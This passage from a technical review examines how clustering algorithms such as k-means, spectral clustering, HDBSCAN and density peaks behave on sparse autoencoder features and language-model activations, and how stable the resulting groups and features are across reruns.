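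Direction can carry information about broad topics and still fail to identify small groups. Suppose every code feature in Gemma-2-2b has a cosine of 0.2 with one shared "code" direction, and the rest of its direction is random. Two code features then have an average cosine of 0.04. Cosines between random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.021, so a researcher who looked at three code features would see little or no similarity. But each feature's cosine with the shared direction is almost ten standard deviations above chance. With thousands of features, the researcher could find that direction, and a classifier could then use it to identify nearly all the code features.

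The window could produce a similar difference, as it did for the Monday and Tuesday features in the previous section. Goodfire describes a temperature group with one feature for cold weather and another for extreme heat. These two features should rarely be active on the same token, but they could easily be active in the same block of 256 tokens. A block that long could also put weekdays and temperatures together, because weather forecasts mention both. Li and colleagues' method might therefore merge the concepts that Bhalla and colleagues were trying to separate.

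The results are compatible, but some of the conclusions drawn from them conflict. Bhalla and colleagues argue that decoder geometry has no special information about which features jointly cover a concept. This is too strong as a general claim, because Engels and colleagues found circles using cosine similarity, and Li and colleagues found higher phi between features with similar directions. But Li and colleagues' result does not justify replacing co-occurrence with cosine similarity when looking for a particular concept.

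With fairly little compute, a researcher could separate the effects of window and scale by repeating Li and colleagues' comparison on the same SAE with windows of 1, 16 and 256 tokens and with 2 to 1,000 groups. If the window explains the difference, the AMI between direction and co-occurrence should fall as the window shrinks, even with a few large groups. If scale explains it, the AMI should fall as the number of groups rises, even with the longest window.

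To decide which measure finds concepts, a researcher would need labels for many more concepts, perhaps 100, in one SAE. They would select all the features that respond to each concept on labelled prompts, without using the features' directions or joint firing, and then compute every measure on separate text. They would score each measure by the AMI between its groups and the labelled concepts, and compare that score with a baseline that shuffles features of similar firing rate. If cosine still failed with every member of each concept included, Bhalla and colleagues' finding would hold well beyond their nine features. If cosine succeeded, it probably failed in their study because of how they chose the features.

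## Clustering algorithms and the structure each assumes

Every clustering algorithm assumes that groups have a certain shape. Most algorithms return groups even when the data have groups of another shape or no groups.

| Algorithm | Kind of group it assumes | What the researcher sets | Leaves items out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K-means | Round, of similar width | Number of groups | No |
| Agglomerative clustering | Depends on the linkage rule | Number of groups or a cut-off | No |
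| Spectral clustering | Well-connected part of a graph | Number of groups | No |
| Community detection | Part of a graph with more internal links than expected | Resolution | Usually not |
| Subspace clustering | Flat, passing through the origin | Number of groups, often their dimension | No |
| HDBSCAN | Dense region surrounded by a sparser one | Minimum group size | Yes |
| Density peaks | Region around one peak of density | Confidence level | No |

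### K-means

K-means divides $N$ points into $k$ groups by choosing $k$ centres $\mu_c$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{c}\, \|x_i - \mu_c\|^2 .$$

The usual k-means algorithm assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. No step can increase the sum of squared distances from points to their centres, so the algorithm always stops, though not necessarily at the best division. The boundary between two neighbouring groups is flat and lies halfway between their centres. K-means therefore suits round groups of similar width and tends to cut a long group into pieces.

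Averaging many points to get a cluster centre removes much of the noise in individual distances, which helps in high dimensions, but each point also shifts its own centre towards itself. If we divide a cluster-free Gaussian cloud at random into groups of $n$ points, a point's squared distance to its own centre is about $2d/n$ smaller than to another group's centre. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 points per group, this difference is 82, with a standard deviation of 18, so k-means would leave almost every point in its random group. With 10,000 points per group, the difference falls to 0.8 and no longer matters.

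K-means works better on large samples of activations than on decoder directions. Dividing 16,384 directions into 1,000 groups leaves about 16 in each, in a space of perhaps 2,304 dimensions. Unless the true clusters are tight, the result will depend heavily on the starting centres. Li and colleagues used k-means in their search for relations between words.

### Agglomerative clustering

Agglomerative clustering starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, which produces a tree. Cutting the tree at some height gives the final groups. The *linkage rule* defines the distance between two groups. Single linkage uses the shortest distance between their members, complete linkage the longest, and average linkage the mean. Ward's method uses how much merging the two groups would increase the sum of squared distances that k-means minimises, so it also favours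 round groups.

Several methods from earlier sections are equivalent to single linkage. For example, Clarke and colleagues linked all pairs of features above a cut-off and treated each connected group as a cluster, which gives the same groups as cutting a single-linkage tree at that cut-off. Single linkage can follow a chain of any shape, so linking neighbours can recover a ring of weekdays.

The drawback is that one link is enough to merge two groups. In the earlier example of two Gaussian clusters with means 13.5 apart, about 98% of each point's ten nearest neighbours came from its own cluster. If we link each of the 10,000 points to those ten neighbours, roughly 2,000 of the 100,000 links connect points in different clusters, so the two clusters become one connected group.

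Average linkage is less sensitive to any single distance once the groups are large, because it averages the distances over all pairs of points between them. However, its first merges still depend on individual distances, and the algorithm never undoes a merge.

### Spectral clustering

Spectral clustering works on an affinity graph. Let $A_{ij}$ be the similarity of items $i$ and $j$, let $g_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$ be the total similarity of item $i$ to all others, and let $G$ be the diagonal matrix of these totals.

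1. Compute the matrix $L = I - G^{-1/2} A\, G^{-1/2}$.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues.
3. Describe each item by its $k$ entries in those eigenvectors, usually rescaled to length 1.
4. Run k-means on these short descriptions.

To see why this works, give each item a number $v_i$. Then

$$v^\top L\, v = \frac12 \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \Big( \frac{v_i}{\sqrt{g_i}} - \frac{v_j}{\sqrt{g_j}} \Big)^2 ,$$

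which is small when strongly linked items have similar scaled values. If the graph consists of $k$ disconnected pieces, the first $k$ eigenvectors give every item in a piece the same description, and k-means only has to separate $k$ distinct points. The pieces can have any shape in the original space.

In high dimensions, the result of spectral clustering depends on how reliable the links between points are, because hubs can connect unrelated groups. A full similarity matrix for 16,384 features has about 268 million entries, and the computation required rises steeply as features are added, so Engels and colleagues used spectral clustering for GPT-2 but not for their larger Mistral-7B dictionary.

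The derivation assumes that similarities are never negative. With negative similarities, a total $g_i$ can be zero or negative, which breaks the step that uses its square root, and $v^\top L\,v$ can be negative. Cosine and phi can both be negative, so the researcher has to convert them to nonnegative values first.

| Treatment of a similarity $s$ | Unrelated pair | Opposite pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
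| Set negative values to 0 | About 0 | 0 |
| Use $(1+s)/2$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Use the absolute value | About 0 | 1 |
| Keep the sign, but compute $g_i$ from absolute values | About 0 | Pushed apart |

Rescaling cosine similarities $s$ to $(1+s)/2$ can obscure the real relationships between features. Suppose a feature has a cosine of 0.8 with ten relatives and is unrelated to 16,373 other features. After rescaling, the relatives account for only 0.1% of its total similarity. If we set negative cosines to 0 instead, they account for about 6% in a 2,304-dimensional space. Keeping only each feature's nearest neighbours removes most of the remaining similarity to unrelated features.

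Keeping the sign would also tend to break up the ring of weekdays, because days on opposite sides of it have a cosine of −0.90 and the algorithm would tend to separate them. For phi, setting negative values to 0 changes the numbers very little, because phi is close to 0 for rare features that exclude each other. But it removes the distinction between features that exclude each other and independent features.

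Another option is to convert distances into weights that are always positive. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, link each point to its 45 nearest neighbours with weight

$$A_{xy} = \exp\Big( -\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{\sigma_x\, \sigma_y} \Big) ,$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the distance from $x$ to its 45th neighbour. This adapts to local density. If two linked points have the same $\sigma$, the weight lies between 0.37 and 1, so when distances are concentrated the choice of links matters more than their weights.

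### Community detection

Community detection also divides a graph, but the algorithm chooses the number of groups. Louvain and Leiden, which Bhalla and colleagues and *Anatomy of Post-Training* applied to SAE features, usually maximise *modularity*:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2M} \sum_{i,j\ \text{in same group}} \Big( A_{ij} - \frac{g_i\, g_j}{2M} \Big) .$$

Here $2M$ is the sum of all the $g_i$, and the subtracted term is the weight expected between $i$ and $j$ if links were random. Louvain moves items between groups as long as $Q$ rises, then treats each group as a single item and repeats.

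Maximizing modularity tends to merge small groups in large graphs. In a graph of 16,384 features with ten links each, $2M$ is 163,840. Two groups of seven features have 70 link ends each, so random linking would give $70 \times 70 / 163{,}840 = 0.03$ links between them. A single link exceeds that, so merging the groups raises $Q$. Two equal-sized groups joined by one link would stay separate only if each had about 40 features or more. A resolution parameter that multiplies the subtracted term can preserve smaller groups, but the researcher's choice of its value again influences the number of groups.

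### Susceptibility clusters

Gordon and colleagues looked for groups of tokens one at a time, using *susceptibilities* instead of activations. For each token in its context, they estimated how 32 components of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, would respond if the training data contained slightly more of that token in that context. These responses are the token's susceptibilities, and two tokens should have similar ones if the model predicts them for similar reasons.

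The data were 780,000 tokens in context, drawn equally from 13 kinds of text. A shared pattern of response accounted for 71% of the variance, so Gordon and colleagues standardised each component and then subtracted each token's average response. They measured how separate a group $S$ is by its *conductance*, the weight of links leaving $S$ divided by the total weight attached to $S$ (or to the rest of the graph, if that is smaller). The search has four steps:

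1. Pick a random unvisited point and simulate a random walk that keeps returning to it.
2. Rank the other points by how often the walk visits them.
3. Find the cut in this ranking that gives the lowest conductance.
4. If the best group contains more than 99% of the points visited, discard them as part of the main body. If it has fewer than 20 points, discard the starting point. Otherwise, save the group.

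They repeated this until fewer than 0.1% of points remained, and found 510 clusters. One contained different variable names after a multiplication sign. Others separated uses of the same token, such as an asterisk for multiplication and one for Markdown formatting. Gordon and colleagues examined a random sample of 30 clusters and judged that, in most of them, a single theme described more than 90% of the members. The clusters have 976 members on average, so together they cover at most 64% of the data.

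They then compared the clusters with features from SAEs trained on a larger model, Pythia-70M. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active, relative to the surrounding text, on at least 80% of a sample of the cluster's tokens. By this test, 259 clusters (50.8%) had a match. Most of the matching features were unusually active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters.

That baseline is fairly easy to beat. Many clusters consist mostly of one or a few tokens, so a feature that fires on every opening parenthesis would match a cluster of parentheses in function calls but rarely fire on other clusters chosen at random. Testing the feature on clusters that contain the same token in a different role would be more informative. The search also covered about 98,000 features in three layers, which gave each cluster many chances to match.

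The number of clusters is not strong evidence by itself. When Gordon and colleagues replaced their sampling of the model's weights with plain Gaussian noise, they still found 288 clusters, though these were smaller, contained less varied tokens, and no longer separated opening quotation marks from closing ones. Larger Pythia models gave 241 to 358 clusters. The original 510 clusters remained better connected internally than random sets in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but clusters that share a token might do so in any language model.

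### Subspace clustering

K-means represents each group by a point. Subspace clustering represents it by a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space through the origin. If $P_c$ projects a vector onto subspace $c$, the objective is

$$\sum_i \min_c \|x_i - P_c\, x_i\|^2 .$$

The algorithm alternates between assigning each vector to the subspace that leaves the smallest remainder after projection and refitting each subspace to its assigned vectors. Perpendicular vectors can therefore belong to the same group. For example, January and April have a cosine of 0 on an evenly spaced ring of months, but both lie in the ring's plane.

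This flexibility is risky in high dimensions when groups are small. Any three directions lie in some three-dimensional subspace, so a perfect fit to three directions is no evidence that they are related. Even with 21 perpendicular directions, the best three-dimensional subspace captures 3/21, or 14%, of the total squared length. A fit needs to be compared with fits to random groups of the same size.

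*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* divides 16,384 decoder directions from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B into 512 groups and, separately, into 768. It then fits triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts to each group's contribution to the activations. The rationale is that a model unsure which of three situations it is in could represent its probabilities as a point in a triangle, with one corner per situation.

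Thirteen groups, with between 4 and 26 features, passed the geometric screening. When the features were divided randomly into groups of the same sizes, only three groups passed. The next test was whether a token's position in the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature. Five of the 13 groups passed this test near the corners, in the interior or both. None of the three random groups passed according to the reported p-values, although a caption in the paper says one did.

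The prediction result is weaker evidence than the screening result, because if five passes fell at random among the 16 groups, all three random groups would still fail 29% of the time. Steering the model towards a corner also did not distinguish real groups from random ones, since their scores overlapped. The most promising group, six features that seemed to represent grammatical person, had the highest steering score (0.419, against 0.358 for the best random group). But it improved prediction only near the corners, whereas a true mixture should improve it most between them.

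### HDBSCAN

The algorithms so far, apart from Gordon and colleagues' search, put every item in a group. HDBSCAN looks for dense regions and labels the remaining points as noise. It starts from the *core distance* $\kappa(x)$, the distance from $x$ to its $s$-th nearest neighbour, where the researcher chooses $s$. The *mutual reachability distance* between two points is

$$d_{\text{mr}}(x,y) = \max\{\kappa(x),\ \kappa(y),\ \|x-y\|\} .$$

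If two points are 1 apart and have core distances of 1 and 5, their mutual reachability distance is 5, the largest of the three values. A point in a sparse region therefore has a large mutual reachability distance to every other point, even its closest neighbors, which makes it harder for stray points to form bridges between clusters.

1. Build a single-linkage tree from the mutual reachability distances.
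2. Lower the cut-off from the top of the tree. When a group splits, count both parts as new clusters only if each has at least the minimum size. Otherwise, treat the smaller part as points that have dropped out.
3. Choose clusters from the tree. The *leaf* rule takes the smallest clusters, at the tips. The *excess of mass* rule takes those that keep many points over a wide range of cut-offs.
4. Label all points outside the chosen clusters as noise.

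The clusters can have any shape, but they must be clearly denser than their surroundings. Suppose core distances are around 1 inside two clusters and around 3 between them. A cut-off of 2 separates the clusters and keeps nearly all their members. If distances are concentrated, these values might instead be 87 and 88, with random variation of about 1 among the members. A cut-off low enough to separate the clusters then also excludes many of their members, which are labelled as noise.

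### HDBSCAN on decoder directions

HDBSCAN can label most features as noise. In an early informal study, *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters of the SAE Decoder*, a group called Team Steer used it with cosine similarity to cluster the decoder directions of SAEs for each layer of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. It labelled more than 90% of features as noise in every layer of Gemma-2-2B. In the best layer of GPT-2 Small, it placed about 35% of features in clusters.

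Many decoder directions are nearly perpendicular to almost all the others, so there is little density contrast. In one of the study's reported settings, the minimum cluster size was three, so a pair of related features could never form a cluster.

The remaining clusters were often easy to interpret. One in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small had 17 features, all for compass directions, including four for "north" and its variants. Another had features for the days of the week and one for "yesterday", and the days formed a ring like the one Engels and colleagues had found. A third had 11 features whose individual descriptions ranged from olive oil to punctuation, but the description of the whole cluster was cooking instructions.

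Team Steer picked these examples because they were interesting, and did not report how many clusters were readable or compare them with random groups. The team also tried k-means and agglomerative clustering, with mixed results. The study is useful mainly as a warning that a high noise rate does not mean most features are unrelated, because HDBSCAN would also label a feature as noise if it had only one close neighbor.

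### Higher coverage without clusters

More recent work on activations had the same problem with noise. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, clustered inputs by the activations of a whole layer in DeepRx, a neural network that recovers transmitted bits from radio signals. An existing method, which averages each channel's activations and uses HDBSCAN's leaf rule, left 59–97% of inputs unclustered on DeepRx and 73–95% on ResNet-50, an image classifier.

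Tuononen and colleagues standardised each channel, estimated the distribution of its values instead of averaging them, and compared the distributions using a distance designed for probabilities. These changes alone did not reduce the number of unclustered inputs, but switching from the leaf rule to excess of mass did. In one layer of DeepRx, with a minimum cluster size of 5, the number fell from 39,146 out of 40,000 to 6,885.

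But 33,063 of the 33,115 clustered inputs were now in a single cluster, and the other seven clusters had 5 to 14 members each. The clustering scored 0.01 on a standard measure for density-based clusters, which runs from −1 to 1. When Tuononen and colleagues plotted the activations, they saw a continuous shape along which the signal-to-noise ratio changed gradually. This is plausible because a radio receiver does not need to divide signal quality into separate categories.

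Coverage was also very sensitive to the settings. Raising the minimum cluster size from 3 to 7 increased the number of unclustered inputs from 316 to 22,137. When Tuononen and colleagues ran HDBSCAN on raw activations, it labelled every input as noise.

A test of the improved method checked whether unfamiliar signals fell outside the clusters. The method put only two unfamiliar signals in a cluster, while the existing method put 15.6% of them in one. It also clustered fewer familiar signals, 79.0% against 91.8%. These results suggest a useful way to detect unusual inputs, but they are not evidence of separate concepts, because one large cluster covering the familiar data can also detect unusual inputs.

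### Density peaks on the intrinsic dimension

Density-based clustering can also use the intrinsic dimension of the data. Doimo and colleagues did this for Llama and Mistral models. They estimated the density at point $i$ as

$$\rho_i = \frac{k}{N\,V_i}, \qquad V_i \propto r_i^{\,d_{\text{int}}} ,$$

where $r_i$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k = 16$. The dimension has an enormous effect. If one point's neighbours are 5% closer than another's, its estimated density is twice as high in 14 dimensions, but about $10^{91}$ times as high in 4,096.

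Next, they found the local peaks in density and assigned every other point to one of them. For each pair of neighbouring peaks, they measured the density at the *saddle*, the densest point on the boundary between them. If either peak was not significantly denser than the saddle, they merged the two peaks. With 16 neighbours, random error in the density is roughly 25%, so a peak has to be nearly twice as dense as the saddle to stay separate at their default confidence level. The resulting clusters can have any shape, and nobody has to choose their number in advance.

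When the prompt contained solved examples, the early layers of Llama-3-8B had 60 to 70 peaks, close to the number of subjects among the questions. Without examples, they had fewer than 40. After layer 16, the number fell to between 10 and 20.

The saddles also show which peaks are related, since a high saddle means two clusters nearly touch. Doimo and colleagues used agglomerative clustering on the peaks to build a tree of subjects. When the prompts included solved examples, one branch contained medicine and biology, and another contained mathematics, physics and chemistry. The repeated examples in the prompts may explain why each subject had its own peak, as discussed earlier, but the closeness of related subjects is harder to explain this way.

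In the late layers, fine-tuned models had four or five large clusters that corresponded to the answer letters A to D. The ARI between clusters and correct answers was only about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, but the model answered only 65% of questions correctly. If its clusters followed its own answers exactly, with errors spread evenly over the wrong letters, the ARI would be about 0.28. For Llama-3-70B, which answered 78.5% correctly, the same calculation gives 0.51, and the measured value was about 0.45.

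When Llama-3-8B was given solved examples instead of being fine-tuned, the ARI in its late layers stayed below 0.05, even though its accuracy was similar. The activations must still contain the answer, since the model produces it from them. Doimo and colleagues point out that points can lie on the correct side of a boundary without forming a separate density peak. Density methods can therefore miss distinctions that a classifier would find.

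Image classifiers show a different progression. Doimo found a single peak in the early layers of ResNet152. Two peaks, one for animals and one for objects, appeared at layer 97, and peaks for individual classes appeared only around layer 140, near the output.

The method needs enough data to estimate density. Doimo and colleagues cite evidence that such estimates are reliable up to about 15 to 20 dimensions. Most layers they studied were within that range, but the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B reached 21.

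### Reducing the dimension before clustering

Many researchers reduce the dimension of their data before clustering. This speeds up computation and, if it removes mostly noise, increases the contrast between near and far points, but it also carries a risk that depends on the reduction method.

PCA can discard information in low-variance directions, as Holmström and colleagues found with languages. But it cannot create a gap between two groups of points, because a projection never increases the distance between two points. If two groups are 10 apart after PCA, they were at least 10 apart before it.

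UMAP and t-SNE are designed to keep neighbours together in a space with few dimensions. UMAP builds a graph of nearest neighbours, then arranges the points so that linked points attract each other and unlinked points repel each other. t-SNE converts distances into probabilities of being neighbours and searches for an arrangement with similar probabilities. Neither preserves long distances well, so the sizes of groups and the gaps between them may mean very little. Both can also split a continuous shape into pieces.

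Tuononen and colleagues tested this by running HDBSCAN with and without UMAP on the same activations. In one layer of DeepRx, UMAP raised the number of clustered inputs from about 19,000 to 24,000 and the number of clusters from 139 to 1,176. The 139 clusters found without UMAP were at least partly interpretable, with some at the low and high ends of the signal-to-noise ratio. The 1,176 found with UMAP had no clear relation to any physical property the researchers recorded.

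In the layer where HDBSCAN had found one large cluster and seven tiny ones, using UMAP produced about 1,000 clusters. The number of clusters changed erratically with the settings. With a minimum cluster size of 9, reducing the data to five dimensions gave 2 clusters, while reducing it to ten gave 371.

HDBSCAN's cluster persistence score did not reveal the problem. With a minimum cluster size of 5, the highest score in that layer was 0.07 without UMAP and between 0.35 and 0.51 with it. The score measures only how distinct the clusters are in the reduced data, so it rises when UMAP creates gaps. Without known groups to compare against, Tuononen and colleagues could not prove that the extra clusters were false, and they say only that they suspect tearing. But finding 1,000 groups after UMAP in activations that vary continuously is a strong reason to doubt those groups.

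Some maps of SAE features are built from text descriptions of the features. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had a language model describe 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small language model. They converted the descriptions into vectors and arranged them with a hierarchical version of UMAP. The map has regions for punctuation and for programming symbols, and users can zoom in on rare features.

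Such a map groups features' descriptions rather than their activations or decoder directions. According to its description, one feature in the programming region responds to file extensions but also to words such as "eyes" and "nasal". Marcílio-Jr and Eler presented the map as a tool for browsing and did not test whether its groups reflect anything in the model. It is safer to cluster the original data and use the UMAP map only as an illustration, as Gordon and colleagues did.

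### Choosing the number of clusters

Some studies simply choose a round number of clusters, such as the 1,000 that Engels and colleagues used for GPT-2. This can be reasonable when the clusters are only candidates for further tests.

Otherwise, a common approach is to run k-means with different values of $k$ and look for an *elbow*, where adding another cluster stops reducing the k-means sum by much. In high dimensions, the elbow can be almost invisible. For the two Gaussian clusters with means 13.5 apart in 4,096 dimensions, going from one cluster to two reduces the sum by only 1.1%, because most of the sum comes from noise within the clusters, which the split doesn't remove.

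The *gap statistic* compares the reduction in within-cluster variance with what the same procedure achieves on data without clusters. An evenly spread Gaussian cloud is too weak a baseline for activations, which vary much more in some directions than others. With 100,000 points, such a cloud would give a reduction of less than 0.03%, which makes the 1.1% for the two clusters look very large. A single Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the two clusters gives 0.7%, so most of the apparent evidence for two clusters was only evidence of one direction with high variance.

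Even the stricter baseline cannot distinguish clusters from a continuum. Points spread evenly along that direction, with the same variance, would give a reduction of about 0.8%, which also exceeds the Gaussian baseline even though there are no clusters.

For spectral clustering, a researcher can choose the number of clusters, $k$, by looking for a jump in the eigenvalues of $L$, since $k$ well-separated groups give $k$ eigenvalues near zero. A researcher can also choose the $k$ with the highest average silhouette. HDBSCAN and density peaks determine the number of clusters from the data, but the result still depends on the minimum cluster size for HDBSCAN and the confidence level for density peaks. Doimo and colleagues varied the confidence level and found that clusters from prompts with solved examples changed less than other clusters.

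When the data have no clusters, k-means and spectral clustering still return as many as the researcher requests. HDBSCAN may return one large cluster or label nearly every point as noise, which is more informative. Community detection can be especially misleading on a continuum. Suppose 10,000 points lie along a line, each linked to its five nearest neighbours on either side. Cutting the line into 20 equal pieces gives a modularity of 0.94, close to the maximum of 1, and the pieces have very low conductance, because very few links cross the cuts. Gordon and colleagues' rule for discarding the main body offers some protection, since on a continuum the best group usually contains almost everything the random walk visited.

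A more direct test is to check whether density dips between two neighbouring clusters. The researcher projects the points onto the line through the two centres and sees whether they form two separate bumps. This should be done with points that were not used in the clustering, because each centre lies closer to the points that determined it than to new ones. Two random groups of 100 points from a single Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions would appear nine standard deviations apart on this line, while new points from the same cloud would form a single bump in the middle. Researchers can easily record new activations, but they can get new decoder directions only from another SAE.

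## Stability of features and groupings across reruns

A grouping is *stable* if it reappears when a researcher repeats the analysis. The researcher can repeat it in four ways, and a grouping can reappear under one but not another.

| What changes | How to check | What a failure suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The algorithm's random start | Rerun it and compute the ARI between runs | The search gets stuck, or the data have no preferred division into that many groups |
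| The sample of text | Cluster again on random subsets of the documents | The groups reflect accidents of the sample |
| A setting, such as the number of clusters | Vary it and see which groups survive | The setting produced the groups |
| The SAE | Train another one and match the features, or compare subspaces | The groups depend on how one SAE happened to divide the activations |

### A new start

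To check stability across reruns, a researcher can run the clustering algorithm 20 times and average the adjusted Rand index (ARI) over all 190 pairs of runs. Agglomerative clustering has no random start, so it passes this check automatically.

K-means often gives different groupings when rerun, even when the data have clear clusters. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009) explains why. If the clusters are far apart, centres rarely move from one to another, so the result depends on how many starting centres fall in each cluster. If the data have ten equal clusters and k-means starts from ten random points, the chance that every cluster gets exactly one is $10!/10^{10}$, or about one in 2,800. In nearly every run, some cluster gets at least two starting centres and another gets none.

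For this reason, researchers usually spread out the starting centres and keep the run with the smallest sum of squared distances. If the best runs agree, the others differed only because they stopped at worse solutions. The data probably have no clearly best division into that many groups if runs with almost the same sum disagree.

Agreement between runs usually falls as the number of clusters rises. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) ran k-means five times on the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, and the ARI between runs was lower with more clusters, though it stayed far above zero. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) found the same pattern with mixture models that grouped neurons from mouse visual cortex. Agreement was even lower when the researchers retrained the network that represents each neuron as a vector, so restarting only the clustering algorithm can make groups look more stable than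 they are.

Reruns with a high ARI can still differ in ways that matter. *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG* (2026) ran Leiden ten times on networks of facts extracted from text. The average ARI was 0.94, but the items that a question-answering system retrieved using the groups had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.73 between runs. The conclusion drawn from the groups is therefore worth checking as well as the groups themselves. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) did this by running k-means 50 times on data from Qwen3 models and checking which group contained most of the data from another model. The answer matched the original in 42 of the 50 runs.

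### A new sample of text

A researcher can test the effect of the sample by resampling:

1. Draw a random 80% of the documents, keeping each one whole.
2. Repeat the whole analysis on this subset, including any centring or standardising.
3. Compute the ARI between the new and original groupings on the items that appear in both.
4. Repeat 100 times or more and report the spread as well as the average.

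*Sparse Contextual Coupling Reshapes Diffusion Geometry in Multilayer Hypergraphs* (2026) used this procedure on networks of genes, dropping genes instead of documents, and got an ARI of about 0.6. The test is fairly lenient because each subset contains most of the original data. A stricter version splits the documents into two halves and clusters each half separately. With k-means, the researcher can then assign every activation to its nearest centre in each half's clustering, which gives two groupings of the same activations.

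An average ARI does not show which groups are stable. The *consensus matrix* does, by recording for each pair of items how often they end up together:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\text{runs that put } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the same group}}{\text{runs that include both } i \text{ and } j} .$$

*Do Waders, Swimmers, and Divers Exist?* (2026) computed this matrix from 1,000 subsets of theme park visitors, each with 80% of the data. If subsets are drawn item by item, about 64 of every 100 include a given pair. If the pair is grouped together in 48 of those 64, $C_{ij}$ is 0.75. In a stable group, values are near 1 between members and near 0 between members and all other items. Items with many values around 0.5 lie on a border between groups.

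The matrix can also produce a final grouping. *TriTopic* (2026), a method for finding topics in documents, runs Leiden several times, treats $1 - C_{ij}$ as a distance and applies agglomerative clustering with average linkage. It then chooses the grouping with the highest average ARI with the individual runs. Averaging makes the result more repeatable but can hide how much the runs disagreed, so a paper should also report the ARI between runs.

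For hierarchical clustering, a researcher can resample the data and count how often each branch of the tree reappears. *Scaling Self-Supervised Speech Models Uncovers Deep Linguistic Relationships* (2026) did this for a tree of 49 languages, built with Ward's method from each language's average representation in a speech model. It resampled the audio files 1,000 times and used the share of the resulting trees that contained a branch as the confidence in that branch.

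### A changed setting

The ARI is harder to interpret when the number of clusters changes. Suppose one run finds 16 equal groups and another splits each of them in half. Every new group lies within one original group, yet the ARI is only 0.65. It is better to match each original group to the new group with the highest Jaccard overlap and see which groups persist over a range of settings. The weekday cluster that Engels and colleagues found in Mistral-7B passed a check of this kind, since it appeared at several cosine thresholds.

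Researchers also use stability to choose the number of clusters. They resample the data for each $k$ and choose the value with the most consistent groups. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) reviews this practice. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) gives the underlying principle that a meaningful clustering should be good and also the only good one when the data change slightly.

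Stability across reruns can rule out some values of $k$, the number of clusters, without identifying the right one. If $k$ is too large, k-means has to split a real cluster, and different runs may split different ones. If $k$ is too small, it has to merge real clusters, but it may merge the same ones every time. For example, if two of three clusters are close together, $k = 2$ can be as stable as $k = 3$.

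### Few tests compare similarity measures

Very few studies have run direct tests of this kind on clusters of activations or SAE features, and there appears to be no published comparison of how stable the groups are under Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and co-occurrence. *Clozing the Gap* comes close, but it varies the number of clusters, not the similarity measure. Some studies rely on a single grouping. For example, *Anatomy of Post-Training* computed its 814 groups of features once and used them unchanged in all later statistics.

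New text can change groups based on co-occurrence but not groups based on decoder directions, so a test on new text would make the co-occurrence groups look less stable even if they reflected the model well. A fair comparison would require training several SAEs, using the same clustering algorithm and number of groups for both measures, and checking whether the groups reappear in each SAE.

Many more studies have tested whether individual features reappear across reruns than whether groups do. Most of the feature studies match features by decoder cosine, so their results cannot show whether cosine or co-occurrence gives more stable groups.

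### How often features reappear

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Features that appeared in only one SAE were often easy to interpret.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random initialization. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. Random directions would almost never reach this threshold.

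The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of the SAEs, and 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. More than a third fell in between, though Gerasimov and colleagues emphasise the two extremes. A study with only a few SAEs cannot reliably identify these intermediate features. With three SAEs, for example, a feature that reappears half the time has a 25% chance of matching in both of the others and looking perfectly stable.

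Removing a random set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to the spelling of words. Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones.

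As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

Stability also depends on the rule that limits how many features fire. When TopK allowed 80 features to fire rather than 32, the share of stable features fell from 62% to 50%. SAEs that penalised the sum of feature strengths had 76–81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but they reconstructed the activations less well. By contrast, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Ablating Archetypes* that Song and colleagues (2025) found TopK SAEs more consistent. Differences in the number of dead features may explain part of this conflict.

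Almost all the features in a small dictionary often reappear when the SAE is retrained. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an SAE with 15 features five times, and 93% of features matched between runs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share was 92% with 512 features, 87% with 4,096 and 55% with 32,768, though the largest SAE also allowed twice as many features to fire. But larger dictionaries are not always less stable. In layer 4 of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6% to 10% and then to 47%.

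### Stable subspaces with unstable features

A feature may not reappear because the new SAE has missed that part of the activations, or because it has divided the same part differently. Bhalla and colleagues would expect the second case if several features tile one curved concept.

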